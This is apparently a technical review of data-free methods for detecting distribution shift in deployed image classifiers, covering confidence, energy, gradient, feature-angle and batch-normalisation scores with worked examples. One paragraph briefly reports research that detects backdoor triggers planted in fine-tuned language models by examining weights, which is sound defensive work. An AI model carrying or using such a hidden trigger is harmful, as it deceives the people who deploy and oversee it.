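# Detecting distribution shift in deployed neural networks without training data, and the case for combining detectors

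## Detecting unfamiliar inputs when the training data are gone

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one class from a fixed list, even an input that belongs to none of them. A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. In the data-free version of the task, whoever builds the detector has only the trained network and the input, with no samples of the training data or of the unfamiliar inputs the detector should flag.

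A park service can download Google's *SpeciesNet* to classify pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports 2,498 categories and more than 65 million training images, some from public repositories and some from users of Wildlife Insights, an online platform for such pictures. The package installs the code and the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, but not the images. The released network has no label for the musky rat-kangaroo, an Australian animal, and the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version to cover it and other local species. Given a photograph of a musky rat-kangaroo, the released network spreads its probability over the labels it does have. The surrounding software can fall back to a broader group such as "mammalia", and it returns "unknown" if none of its rules yields a prediction.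 This is some help when the network's confidence is low, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) points out that trained networks often give confident predictions for inputs unrelated to anything they learned.

Begon and Geurts named this the sample-free setting in their 2021 paper *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*. They observed that developers tend to release models "as is", without having planned for unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who wants a safeguard has to add it later, when the data may be unavailable. Medical and personal records fall under privacy constraints, some datasets are too large to distribute easily, and companies are reluctant to share data with competitors. Sometimes people lose the data through carelessness or lack of storage.

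We can only roughly estimate how common this situation is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models that disclose available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The downward trend is clear enough, but the figures cover text and image generators as well as classifiers, so they don't measure the position of someone running an image classifier.

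Without samples of the training data, an operator cannot train a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs or tune a detector's settings. She also cannot safely alter the original model, because she has no data on which to check that the change did no harm. Begon and Geurts accept these limits partly out of scientific interest, because a detector's performance under them indicates how much information about the training distribution remains inside an ordinary network.

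### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An in-distribution (ID) input, or normal input, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Begon and Geurts write the ideal score as a ratio of densities,

$$h(x)=\frac{D_A(x)}{D_I(x)},$$

where $D_I(x)$ measures how densely normal inputs fall around $x$ and $D_A(x)$ does the same for the OOD inputs. The operator knows neither. Almost nobody could know $D_A$ in advance, since it depends on faulty equipment, user mistakes and malice. $D_I$ went missing with the data, except for whatever trace of it training left in the network, and a data-free detector has to work from that trace.

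Distribution shift is a change between the inputs a network learned from and those it receives in use. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, as with the rat-kangaroo. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) is typical in naming both kinds together, listing novel object categories, unexpected environmental conditions and sensor corruptions. The two also occur together in practice. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) note in *To crop or not to crop*, the paper behind SpeciesNet, that models are less accurate on camera-trap pictures from outside the ecosystems in which they were trained, and a new ecosystem presumably brings both new backgrounds and new animals.

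Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurry dog. It is OOD under the plain definition above, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as ID because the label "dog" still applies, and treats flagging it as a mistake. An operator wants the detector to flag blurry pictures that the network misclassifies, but not those it classifies correctly, because those flags waste a reviewer's time. Most published results cover only semantic shift, so a good score for "OOD detection" usually doesn't measure how well a detector handles images like the blurry dog.

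Shifts also differ in difficulty. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a handwritten digit or random noise is an easy, or far, shift. A photograph of an apple is a hard, or near, shift because it shows a specific object, as the training photographs do. The digit and the apple are both semantic shifts; easy and hard describe distance from the training data, whatever the kind of change. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found semantic closeness too ambiguous to use, so they grouped the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's hard shifts more or less by construction, whereas the same result on CIFAR-10 is a finding. Begon and Geurts caution on the poster for their study that sample-free detection is not suited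 to hard OOD tasks.

All of this concerns a single input. Whether the stream of inputs has changed is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. If cameras that used to photograph mostly deer begin to photograph mostly coyotes, every picture is familiar but the mix has shifted. Conversely, one rat-kangaroo among ten thousand deer is unfamiliar but barely changes the stream. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make a related distinction between methods that score each input independently and "test-time adaptive" methods that use information shared among the inputs received so far.

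Pooling the scores for single inputs can also help answer the second question. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of pictures, but flags 120 of the last thousand instead of the usual 50 or so. Something has probably changed, though the count doesn't show which of the 120 pictures were flagged because of the change. The 5% rate has to be measured on normal data. The inference also assumes that the pictures are roughly independent, which is not the case when motion-triggered cameras shoot in bursts.

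### What the operator can reach

Detectors require different resources, and comparisons between them often ignore this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić et al., 2023) sorts them into three groups by what they need. Black-box methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on a model inside somebody else's product. White-box methods need the model's weights and architecture, which anyone who downloads the model has. Open-box methods need access to the training process, the training data, or a separate set of out-of-distribution examples for training or validation.

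The data-free setting is white-box access without any of the open-box resources. The operator can read any weight and any intermediate value that the network computes for an input, and can also use any black-box method that needs no data. The boundary between black-box and white-box access is a little loose, though this makes no difference to someone who holds the weights. Jelenić and colleagues classify a score computed from the network's raw class outputs as black-box, but a commercial service might well not return those outputs.

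A post-hoc method applies to a finished network without retraining it, but many post-hoc methods still need data. Gupta and colleagues divide them into two groups. Inference-time methods compute the score from what the network produces for the current input. Calibration-time methods first run ID data through the network and store statistics of the results. A nearest-neighbour detector, for example, measures how far the new input lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. It doesn't change the network, but an operator needs the training images or stored representations of them to use it. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that work on internal representations for needing training data, and propose one that uses the weights of the final layer instead.

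Even the inference-time group is not clean. Gupta and colleagues mark three of its members, ReAct, DICE and temperature scaling, as having a calibration component as well, because each has a setting that someone must fit to data. ODIN, a method that perturbs the input slightly before reading off the probabilities, gets three different verdicts:

- Gupta and colleagues list it as purely inference-time.
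- Jelenić and colleagues place it among the post-hoc methods that need OOD validation data to choose their settings.
- Begon and Geurts admit it as sample-free provided the operator keeps the published default settings, and they remark that the default size of the perturbation came from experiments on CIFAR images, which they also use in their own tests.

The third position seems the most useful for an operator, who can use a default constant without any data of her own. But someone else used data to set that constant, and her network may differ from theirs.

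### Logits, features and batch normalisation

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using its weights and passes the results on. Just before the end, the picture has become a single vector $u$, the last-layer features. The final layer turns that vector into one raw number per class, the logits:

$$z = Wu + b.$$

Each class $k$ has its own row of weights $w_k$ in the matrix $W$ and its own constant $b_k$, so its logit is $w_k^{\top}u + b_k$. The logit is large when $u$ is long and points in nearly the same direction as $w_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

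$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

If a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4 for deer, 2 for elk and 1 for coyote, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If every logit were 3 lower, at 1, −1 and −2, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same 84% for deer as a picture with strong evidence. The probabilities also have to sum to one over the known classes, so none is left for "none of these". This is one reason to look at the logits and features, which the network computes before the probabilities.

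Batch normalisation offers a different sort of evidence. Many image networks contain layers of this type, which keep the numbers flowing through the network on a steady scale. An image network's intermediate results come in channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern occurs at each place in the picture. For each channel $c$, the layer subtracts a mean $\mu_c$ and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale $\gamma_c$ and offset $\beta_c$:

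$$y = \frac{z-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad z' = \gamma_c\,y+\beta_c.$$

In these two formulas, $z$ is one number in the channel rather than a logit, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are estimated from the training data and stay in the network after the data are gone. On normal inputs, the standardised values $y$ should have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. If a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new picture produces values averaging 3.5, the standardised average is 3, which is suspicious. An operator can check this without any training images, as long as the network has such layers.

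### Measuring how good a score is

Papers differ in whether a higher score means that an input is more or less likely to be out-of-distribution (OOD). Here, higher means more likely. The standard measure of a detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution (ID) input, counting ties as half.

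The AUROC can be calculated by counting pairs of one ID and one OOD input. A pair is in the right order if the OOD input has the higher score. Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 8, which gives 16 pairs. The OOD inputs at 6, 7 and 8 each score higher than all four ID inputs, which makes 12 correct pairs. The OOD input at 4 scores higher than the ID inputs at 1, 2 and 3, which adds 3 more. So 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 93.75%. A score that ignores its input has an AUROC of 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rank the two groups the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would fix this, but an operator without samples cannot tell that it needs reversing.

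The other common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that pass unflagged when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass. In the toy example, reaching at least 95% means passing all four ID inputs, so the detector can flag only scores above 5. The OOD input at 4 therefore passes, and the FPR95 is 25%. Lu and colleagues define the measure this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Both versions give 25% in the toy example, but in general they differ, so a reader comparing tables from two papers has to check which one each uses.

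Begon and Geurts report AUROC but not FPR95, because setting a threshold at a given acceptance rate requires ID samples, which are not available in their setting. AUROC also does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. However, a detector with a good AUROC still needs a suitable threshold to work as an alarm. In the example, a threshold of 3.5 catches all four OOD inputs but raises one false alarm by flagging an ID input. A threshold of 5.5 raises no false alarms but misses one OOD input, and a threshold of 10 flags nothing. The AUROC is 93.75% in all three cases. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a detector with its threshold left at 5.5 would then flag every input.

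## Scores from the network's predictions and last layer

The simplest data-free scores measure how confident the network is in its prediction. Begon and Geurts justify them by the way networks learn. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a classifier the loss is usually the cross-entropy,

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j\log p_j,$$

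where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The gradient of the loss shows how much the loss would change if some quantity in the network changed slightly. For the logit of class $j$ it is simply $p_j-y_j$. The gradients for all earlier weights are products that include these differences, so when every $p_j$ is close to $y_j$, the gradients are small throughout the network.

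A well-trained network should give most normal inputs a probability near 1 for the correct class and near 0 for the rest. An operator can check for this pattern without knowing the correct class of a new picture. If the highest probability is only 0.6, at least one of the differences $p_j-y_j$ must be at least 0.4 in size, whichever class is correct, which would be unusual for a normal input.

This reasoning assumes that the network is accurate. It also does not directly cover unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary training doesn't penalise confidence on pictures outside the training set. Begon and Geurts tested how much the network's quality matters by pausing the training of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and using its highest probability to tell random noise from normal pictures. The AUROC was 41% when the network classified 75% of its training images correctly, and 95%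 when it classified 97.5% correctly. By the end of training it had fallen to 89%, as the network gained little accuracy and mostly became more confident. This final drop is not much larger than the variation between their three training runs, but house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset gave a similar pattern.

Overconfidence is still a problem. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with the ordinary loss sometimes gave highly confident labels to SVHN digits, which resemble none of the ten classes. Whether this happened depended on the network's random starting point, so two networks trained the same way can differ in how useful their confidence is for detecting shift.

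### Probabilities and entropy

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the basic score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x)=1-\max_j p_j.$$

"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" warns that the probability a network assigns to its predicted class can be misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. A network can give 95% to a wrong answer, but the score is still useful if correct answers on normal inputs tend to get 99%.

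Entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j\log p_j.$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give an MP of 0.4, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. This difference matters less when nearly all the probability is on one class. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly improve on the maximum probability for the usual overconfident networks.

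Generalised entropy (GEN) gives more weight to small probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines it over the $M$ most probable classes, with $p_{(1)}$ the largest probability:

$$\mathrm{GEN}(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(m)})^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, a class with probability 0.001 contributes about 0.5 to the sum, compared with 0.007 to the ordinary entropy. The cut-off $M$ keeps hundreds of negligible classes from dominating the sum. An operator has to borrow values for $M$ and $\gamma$, as with ODIN's default settings.

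### Logits, energy and temperature

The maximum logit score skips the softmax:

$$\mathrm{ML}(x)=-\max_j z_j.$$

The maximum logit became a standard baseline after *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) moved the tests from small image collections to ones with hundreds of classes. Large collections often contain very similar classes. If a picture gives two similar dog breeds a logit of 10 each and everything else a logit near 0, the highest probability is only about 50%, which can make the picture look out-of-distribution even though the maximum logit is still 10.

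Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into one number, the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}.$$

The largest term mostly determines the sum, so the energy is close to the maximum logit score. It is lower by at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

Two inputs with logits (6, 1, 0) and (12, 7, 6) have the same probabilities, with 0.991 for the top class, because the second set is the first with 6 added to each logit. MP, entropy and GEN therefore cannot separate them. Energy is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which gives −6.01 for the first input and −12.01 for the second, so the first counts as more likely to be OOD. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a CIFAR-10 network, in which a normal picture and an SVHN digit had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies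 of −11.19 and −7.11.

They also argue that energy has a theoretical basis. A formula from physics turns energies into probability densities, with low energy meaning high density, and training lowers the energy of the correct class. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the training labels don't determine the level of the energy. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the class probabilities, so adding 6 to every logit for one picture changes the energy but not the loss.

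In practice, weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, largely fixes that level. For any training image, the differences $p_j-y_j$ add up to zero over the classes, so the loss never moves the average of the class weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks this average towards zero. In the CIFAR networks that Begon and Geurts trained, the average weight vector had a length of at most about five millionths, while the predicted class typically had a logit between 10 and 14. The mean logit was therefore close to zero for every input. Logits of (12, 7, 6) would not occur in such a network, because their mean is 8.3.

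Energy can still rank inputs differently from MP when the mean logit is zero, because the runner-up class affects energy less. Suppose a network with ten classes gives a normal picture of a dog a logit of 8 for dog, 5 for cat and −1.625 for each of the others. It gives an unfamiliar picture 6 for one class and −0.667 for each of the other nine. The top probabilities are 95% for the dog and 99% for the unfamiliar picture, so MP wrongly ranks the unfamiliar picture as more normal. Energy ranks them correctly, because lower energy indicates a more normal input and the dog has an energy of −8.05, compared with −6.01 for the unfamiliar picture.

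Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, observed this sort of pattern. A CIFAR-10 picture of a dog had a cat logit close to its dog logit, while the runner-up logits for an unfamiliar picture were all similar. Their remedy was to divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_{j|T}=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{z_i/T}},\qquad \mathrm{T1000}(x)=1-\max_j p_{j|1000}.$$

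At such a high temperature all the exponents are tiny, and $e^{a}$ is nearly $1+a$ when $a$ is tiny. With $k$ for the predicted class and $\bar z$ for the mean logit, this gives

$$p_{k|T}\approx\frac{1}{K}+\frac{z_k-\bar z}{TK}.$$

T1000 is therefore almost a rescaled version of the top logit minus the mean logit. If the mean is near zero, it ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the maximum logit. It does not separate (6, 1, 0) from (12, 7, 6), because the top logit is 3.67 above the mean in both cases. Its values are also awkward to read. For ten classes and a mean of zero, a top logit of 11 gives a score of 0.8989 and a top logit of 6 gives 0.8994. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), researchers began using logits directly because they discovered that a high temperature reduces the softmax score to a function of the logits themselves.

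### ODIN and gradient norms

ODIN, from the same paper by Liang and colleagues, adds a second step to the high temperature. After a first run through the network, it works backwards to find how each pixel affects the probability of the predicted class. It then changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, and runs the altered picture through the network:

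$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log p_{k|T}(x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ODIN}(x)=\mathrm{T1000}(\tilde x).$$

To a first approximation, the change raises $\log p_{k|T}$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute pixel gradients. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for normal pictures in their networks, so the change usually raised those pictures' probabilities more and widened the gap. This finding doesn't follow from the argument about small loss gradients, which concerns gradients with respect to the weights at the ordinary temperature of 1. Implementers should check the sign of the change, because the formula printed in Begon and Geurts has the opposite sign and would make the network less confident in its prediction.

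Liang and colleagues chose $T$ from ten values and $\varepsilon$ from 21, using 1,000 held-out OOD images for each test dataset. Raising the temperature above about 100 made little difference. The perturbation size needs more careful tuning, because too large a value made detection worse.

GradNorm measures a gradient directly, but it compares the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/K$, instead of with a correct label. The gradient for logit $j$ is then $p_j-1/K$, which is large when the network is confident. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, report that these gradients are larger for normal inputs. This is consistent with the argument from training, where gradients are smaller for normal inputs, because in both cases the network is more confident on those inputs.

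Huang and colleagues add up the absolute gradients for the weights of the final layer. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, the score is

$$\mathrm{GN}(x)=-\Big(\sum_i|u_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big|p_j-\frac1K\Big|\Big).$$

The first factor measures the size of the last-layer features, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. The second factor cannot exceed $2(1-1/K)$ and is close to that limit whenever the network is very confident. Among inputs with very confident predictions, differences in GradNorm therefore mostly reflect differences in feature size.

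Huang and colleagues also tried using the predicted class as the target. Normal inputs then had smaller gradients, as Begon and Geurts would expect, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The formula suggests why. With that target, the second factor becomes $2(1-p_k)$, which is twice MP. Normal inputs tend to have large features but a small MP, so the first factor makes their gradients larger while the second makes them smaller. With a uniform target, both factors tend to make them larger.

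*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) argues that nobody has explained why OOD inputs should have smaller gradients under the uniform target. The formula partly explains this by reducing the gradient to feature size and confidence, but it doesn't explain why unfamiliar pictures should have smaller features.

### Length and angle in the last layer

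Begon and Geurts take the logit itself apart. The logit of the predicted class is

$$z_k=w_k^{\top}u+b_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\alpha+b_k,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the features $u$ and the weight vector $w_k$ of that class. Length and angle, separately and combined, give four scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NORM}(x)&=-\lVert u\rVert, & \mathrm{ANG}(x)&=1-\cos\alpha,\\
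\mathrm{PROJ}(x)&=-\lVert u\rVert\cos\alpha, & \mathrm{ACT}(x)&=-w_k^{\top}u.
\end{aligned}$$

An input with features of length 10 at 60° to the weight vector of its predicted class has the same PROJ score, −5, as an input with features of length 5 at 0°. NORM rates the second input as more suspicious because its features are shorter, whereas ANG rates the first as more suspicious because its angle is larger. Begon and Geurts did not expect NORM to work alone, because long features can raise the logits of many classes at once.

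In a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the median ANG was 0.31 (an angle of about 47°) for normal test pictures and 0.58 (about 65°) for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, most of which are not in CIFAR-10. The median feature lengths were almost the same, at 6.3 and 6.0.

PROJ and ACT differ only by the factor $\lVert w_k\rVert$, and ACT differs from the maximum logit only by the constant $b_k$. Begon and Geurts note that both quantities tend to vary little between classes when the training data are balanced, so the three scores rank inputs in much the same way. Camera-trap collections usually contain far more pictures of some species than of others, so this may not hold for a wildlife classifier. An operator can check by comparing the norms of the rows of $W$ and the entries of $b$, which requires no images.

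Three more scores keep only the positive weights. Most modern image networks pass their features through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the last-layer features are never negative. A feature with a positive weight is therefore evidence for the class, and one with a negative weight is evidence against it. In the CIFAR networks of Begon and Geurts, only 36% to 43% of the weights were positive. A class can thus get a high logit partly because there is little evidence against it, even without much evidence for it.

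Let $P$ be the set of features whose weights in $w_k$ are not negative, and let $\lVert\cdot\rVert_P$ be the length of a vector restricted to those features. The positive-only versions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NORM{+}}(x)&=-\lVert u\rVert_P, \qquad \mathrm{ACT{+}}(x)=-\sum_{i\in P}w_{k,i}\,u_i,\\
\mathrm{ANG{+}{+}}(x)&=1-\frac{\sum_{i\in P}w_{k,i}\,u_i}{\lVert w_k\rVert_P\,\lVert u\rVert_P}.
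\end{aligned}$$

For example, let $w_k=(2,1,-3)$. The features (1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) both give $w_k^{\top}u=3$, so they get the same ACT score. The first has less positive evidence, so its ACT+ score is higher (−3 versus −6), which marks it as more suspicious. This reasoning assumes that the features are non-negative. In many vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, the final features can be negative, and a negative feature multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of the class.

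### Reshaping the features first

Some methods alter the features before computing one of the scores above. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which prunes the features by setting the smallest ones to zero, often 90% of the total. One version leaves the remaining features unchanged, another gives them all the same value, and a third multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the features before and after pruning. ASH then passes the result to the later layers and, by default, uses the energy as the score.

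Suppose the features of each of two pictures add up to 100, and the largest tenth account for 40 in the first picture and 60 in the second. The multipliers are then 12.2 and 5.3. The method works if unfamiliar pictures tend to be like the second, with a few abnormally large features. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) relies on the same tendency, but multiplies the logits by $(s_1/s_2)^2$ and leaves the features alone, which keeps the original classification.

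Neither method uses training statistics, but both require choosing a pruning level. For the two versions of ASH that adjust the surviving features, the best level was 65% or 90% on ImageNet, 95% on CIFAR-10, and 85% or 90% on CIFAR-100. Borrowing a level is probably only modestly risky for networks like these, since Djurisic and colleagues found fairly steady results between 60% and 90%.

### Detectors that need training data

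*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) surveys many well-known post-hoc detectors. Each of the following needs something computed from normal data, so it can't be used here.

| Detector | What it measures or changes | What it needs from normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Distance from the features to the class averages, allowing for the usual spread | Averages and covariances of the features |
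| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the closest stored features | The stored features |
| SHE | Similarity to a typical feature pattern for the class | One stored pattern per class |
| ViM | The part of the features outside the main directions of normal variation | Those directions |
| ReAct | Limits unusually large features before scoring | The limit |
| DICE | Drops final-layer weights that usually contribute little | Average contributions |
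| fDBD | Distance from the features to the boundaries between classes | The average feature vector, used for rescaling |

These detectors need very different amounts of data. ReAct needs a single number, which a developer could publish with the weights without releasing any images. An operator cannot reuse the number from another network, because feature sizes differ between networks. The pruning level in ASH is a percentage of each image's features, so it means the same thing in every network. For fDBD, the distances to the boundaries can be computed from $W$ and $b$ alone, and only the rescaling requires normal data. The nearest-neighbour detector needs the most data.

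### Computing cost

The operator already needs a forward pass, which is one run of an input through the network, to get a prediction. After that, MP, entropy, GEN, the maximum logit, energy, T1000 and all the length and angle scores take only a little extra arithmetic. So do logit scaling and ASH, when ASH acts on the last-layer features, because only the final layer has to run again. GradNorm doesn't require computing a gradient through the network, because Huang and colleagues' formula uses only the features and probabilities.

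ODIN is the exception because it requires a backward pass from the output to the pixels and then a second forward pass. Together, these roughly triple the computation for each picture. The device also has to keep the intermediate results of the first forward pass in memory for the backward pass.

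## Scores from stored statistics and intermediate layers

Nearly all of the scores described so far use only the network's final layers, but a trained network also retains information about its training data in earlier layers.

Some of these traces are in the weights. Wang and colleagues' ClaFR method decomposes the final weight matrix to find the directions in feature space that the classifier uses. It then projects an input's features onto those directions and uses the reconstruction error as the score. If the classifier uses only the first of two features, inputs with features (3, 4) and (3, 0) get the same logits, but their errors are 4 and 0.

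*Watch the Weights* (2025) examines the weights of fine-tuned language models, which have been trained further for a narrower purpose. Without any training or calibration data, the method detected every use of a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training) and 91% of queries about material the model had learned to suppress. Detecting inputs tied to a model's training is almost the reverse of detecting unfamiliar ones, but the results suggest that weights can hold a lot of information about training.

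The most direct record is in the batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers normalise each batch of images with the batch's own mean and variance, and keep a running average for later use:

$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \lambda\bar\mu+(1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

*Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.99 as a typical value of $\lambda$. With this value, the last 100 batches carry 63% of the weight, so the stored mean describes the training data as the nearly finished network processed them. The stored statistics are coarse, with only two numbers per channel, pooled across all classes, and no information about which channels tend to rise and fall together.

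### Departures from the stored means and variances

Begon and Geurts build four scores from how far the standardised values $y$ depart from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a channel $c$ with $n_c$ positions in its grid, let

$$M_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}y_{c,i},\qquad S_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(y_{c,i}-M_c)^2},\qquad V_c=(n_c-1)\,S_c^2.$$

Over all $C$ channels in the batch-normalisation layers, the scores are

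$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{DMS}&=\frac1C\sum_c M_c^2, & \mathrm{DMS\text{-}AOS}&=\frac1C\sum_c\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}y_{c,i}^2,\\
\mathrm{DSS}&=\frac1C\sum_c (S_c-1)^2, & \mathrm{DSS\text{-}EXT}&=\frac1C\sum_c \mathbf 1[V_c\text{ is extreme}].
\end{aligned}$$

DMS measures the departure of the mean, and DSS measures the departure of the spread. DSS-EXT is the share of channels with an extreme spread, meaning that $V_c$ falls in the lowest or highest 5% of a chi-squared distribution with $n_c-1$ degrees of freedom. $V_c$ would follow this distribution if the values were independent and normally distributed.

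Suppose a network has two channels, each with a grid of four positions, and receives a new picture:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored mean and standard deviation | 10 and 2 | 5 and 1 |
| Values for the new picture | 12, 14, 12, 14 | 2, 8, 2, 8 |
| Standardised values $y$ | 1, 2, 1, 2 | −3, 3, −3, 3 |
| $M_c$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $S_c$ | 0.58 | 3.46 |
| $V_c$ | 1 | 36 |

DMS is (2.25 + 0)/2, or about 1.13. Channel 2 adds nothing because its high and low values cancel. DSS is (0.18 + 6.07)/2, or about 3.13, and nearly all of it comes from channel 2. With three degrees of freedom, $V_c$ is extreme below 0.35 or above 7.81, so one of the two channels is extreme and DSS-EXT is 0.5.

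DMS-AOS is (2.5 + 9)/2 = 5.75. It combines both kinds of departure, because the average of the squares equals $M_c^2 + \frac{n_c-1}{n_c}S_c^2$. It is therefore usually about 1 rather than 0 on normal inputs, and an image with very little contrast can score lower than a normal one. DSS avoids this problem because it rises when the spread is either too small or too large.

Looking at the spread has some independent support. Many networks reduce each channel to its average just before the last layer, so the grids (0, 0, 0, 8) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both become 2. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAVIS* that this step discards useful evidence, particularly each channel's variance and largest value.

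The assumptions behind these scores are only roughly true. The stored variance covers differences between pictures as well as within them. If half the training pictures are dark and half are bright, a typical picture of either kind has a mean some way from 0 and a spread below 1. Neighbouring positions in a picture also tend to have similar values, but DSS-EXT assumes they are independent. A 32 × 32 channel counts as extreme if $S_c$ falls outside the range of roughly 0.96 to 1.04, as it probably does for most photographs. DSS-EXT can still rank inputs, but its 10% false-positive rate per channel shouldn't be taken literally.

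The published scale of DMS is also puzzling. Under the formula above, its average on normal images should be at most about 1, because the variation in $M_c$ is only part of a total variance of 1, but Begon and Geurts report a median of 10.4 for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. Their code probably averages within each layer and then sums across layers, so the scaling is worth checking before reusing their values.

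Begon and Geurts also define versions with the prefix IN-, which use only the input normalisation. Before a colour picture enters the network, the software subtracts a stored mean from each of the red, green and blue channels and divides by a stored standard deviation. Users need these six numbers to run the network, so the network normally comes with them. The IN- scores treat this step as one more batch-normalisation layer and apply the same formulas. They work with any architecture, but they measure only overall brightness, colour and contrast, so shuffling a photograph's pixels would not change them.

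Begon and Geurts had no data to identify the most useful layers, so they used either the input alone or every layer. In their tests, the AUROC was often far below 50%, and the results of the all-layer versions also varied with the network and its random initialization.

### Batches and their means

Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD), the method of Dong and colleagues, also compares activations with the stored means. For each channel, it takes the average activation over a batch of inputs and all positions, and subtracts the stored mean:

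$$\mathrm{NMD}_c=\mu_c(\text{batch})-\bar\mu_c.$$

The simplest version averages the absolute values of these differences over all channels. Unlike DMS, it doesn't divide by the stored standard deviation, so channels with large activations count for more.

Dong and colleagues tested this version on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 batches of normal images and 100 batches of SVHN house numbers. With four images per batch, the AUROC was 99.9%. An untrained ResNet-34 could not separate the two groups, so the signal comes from training.

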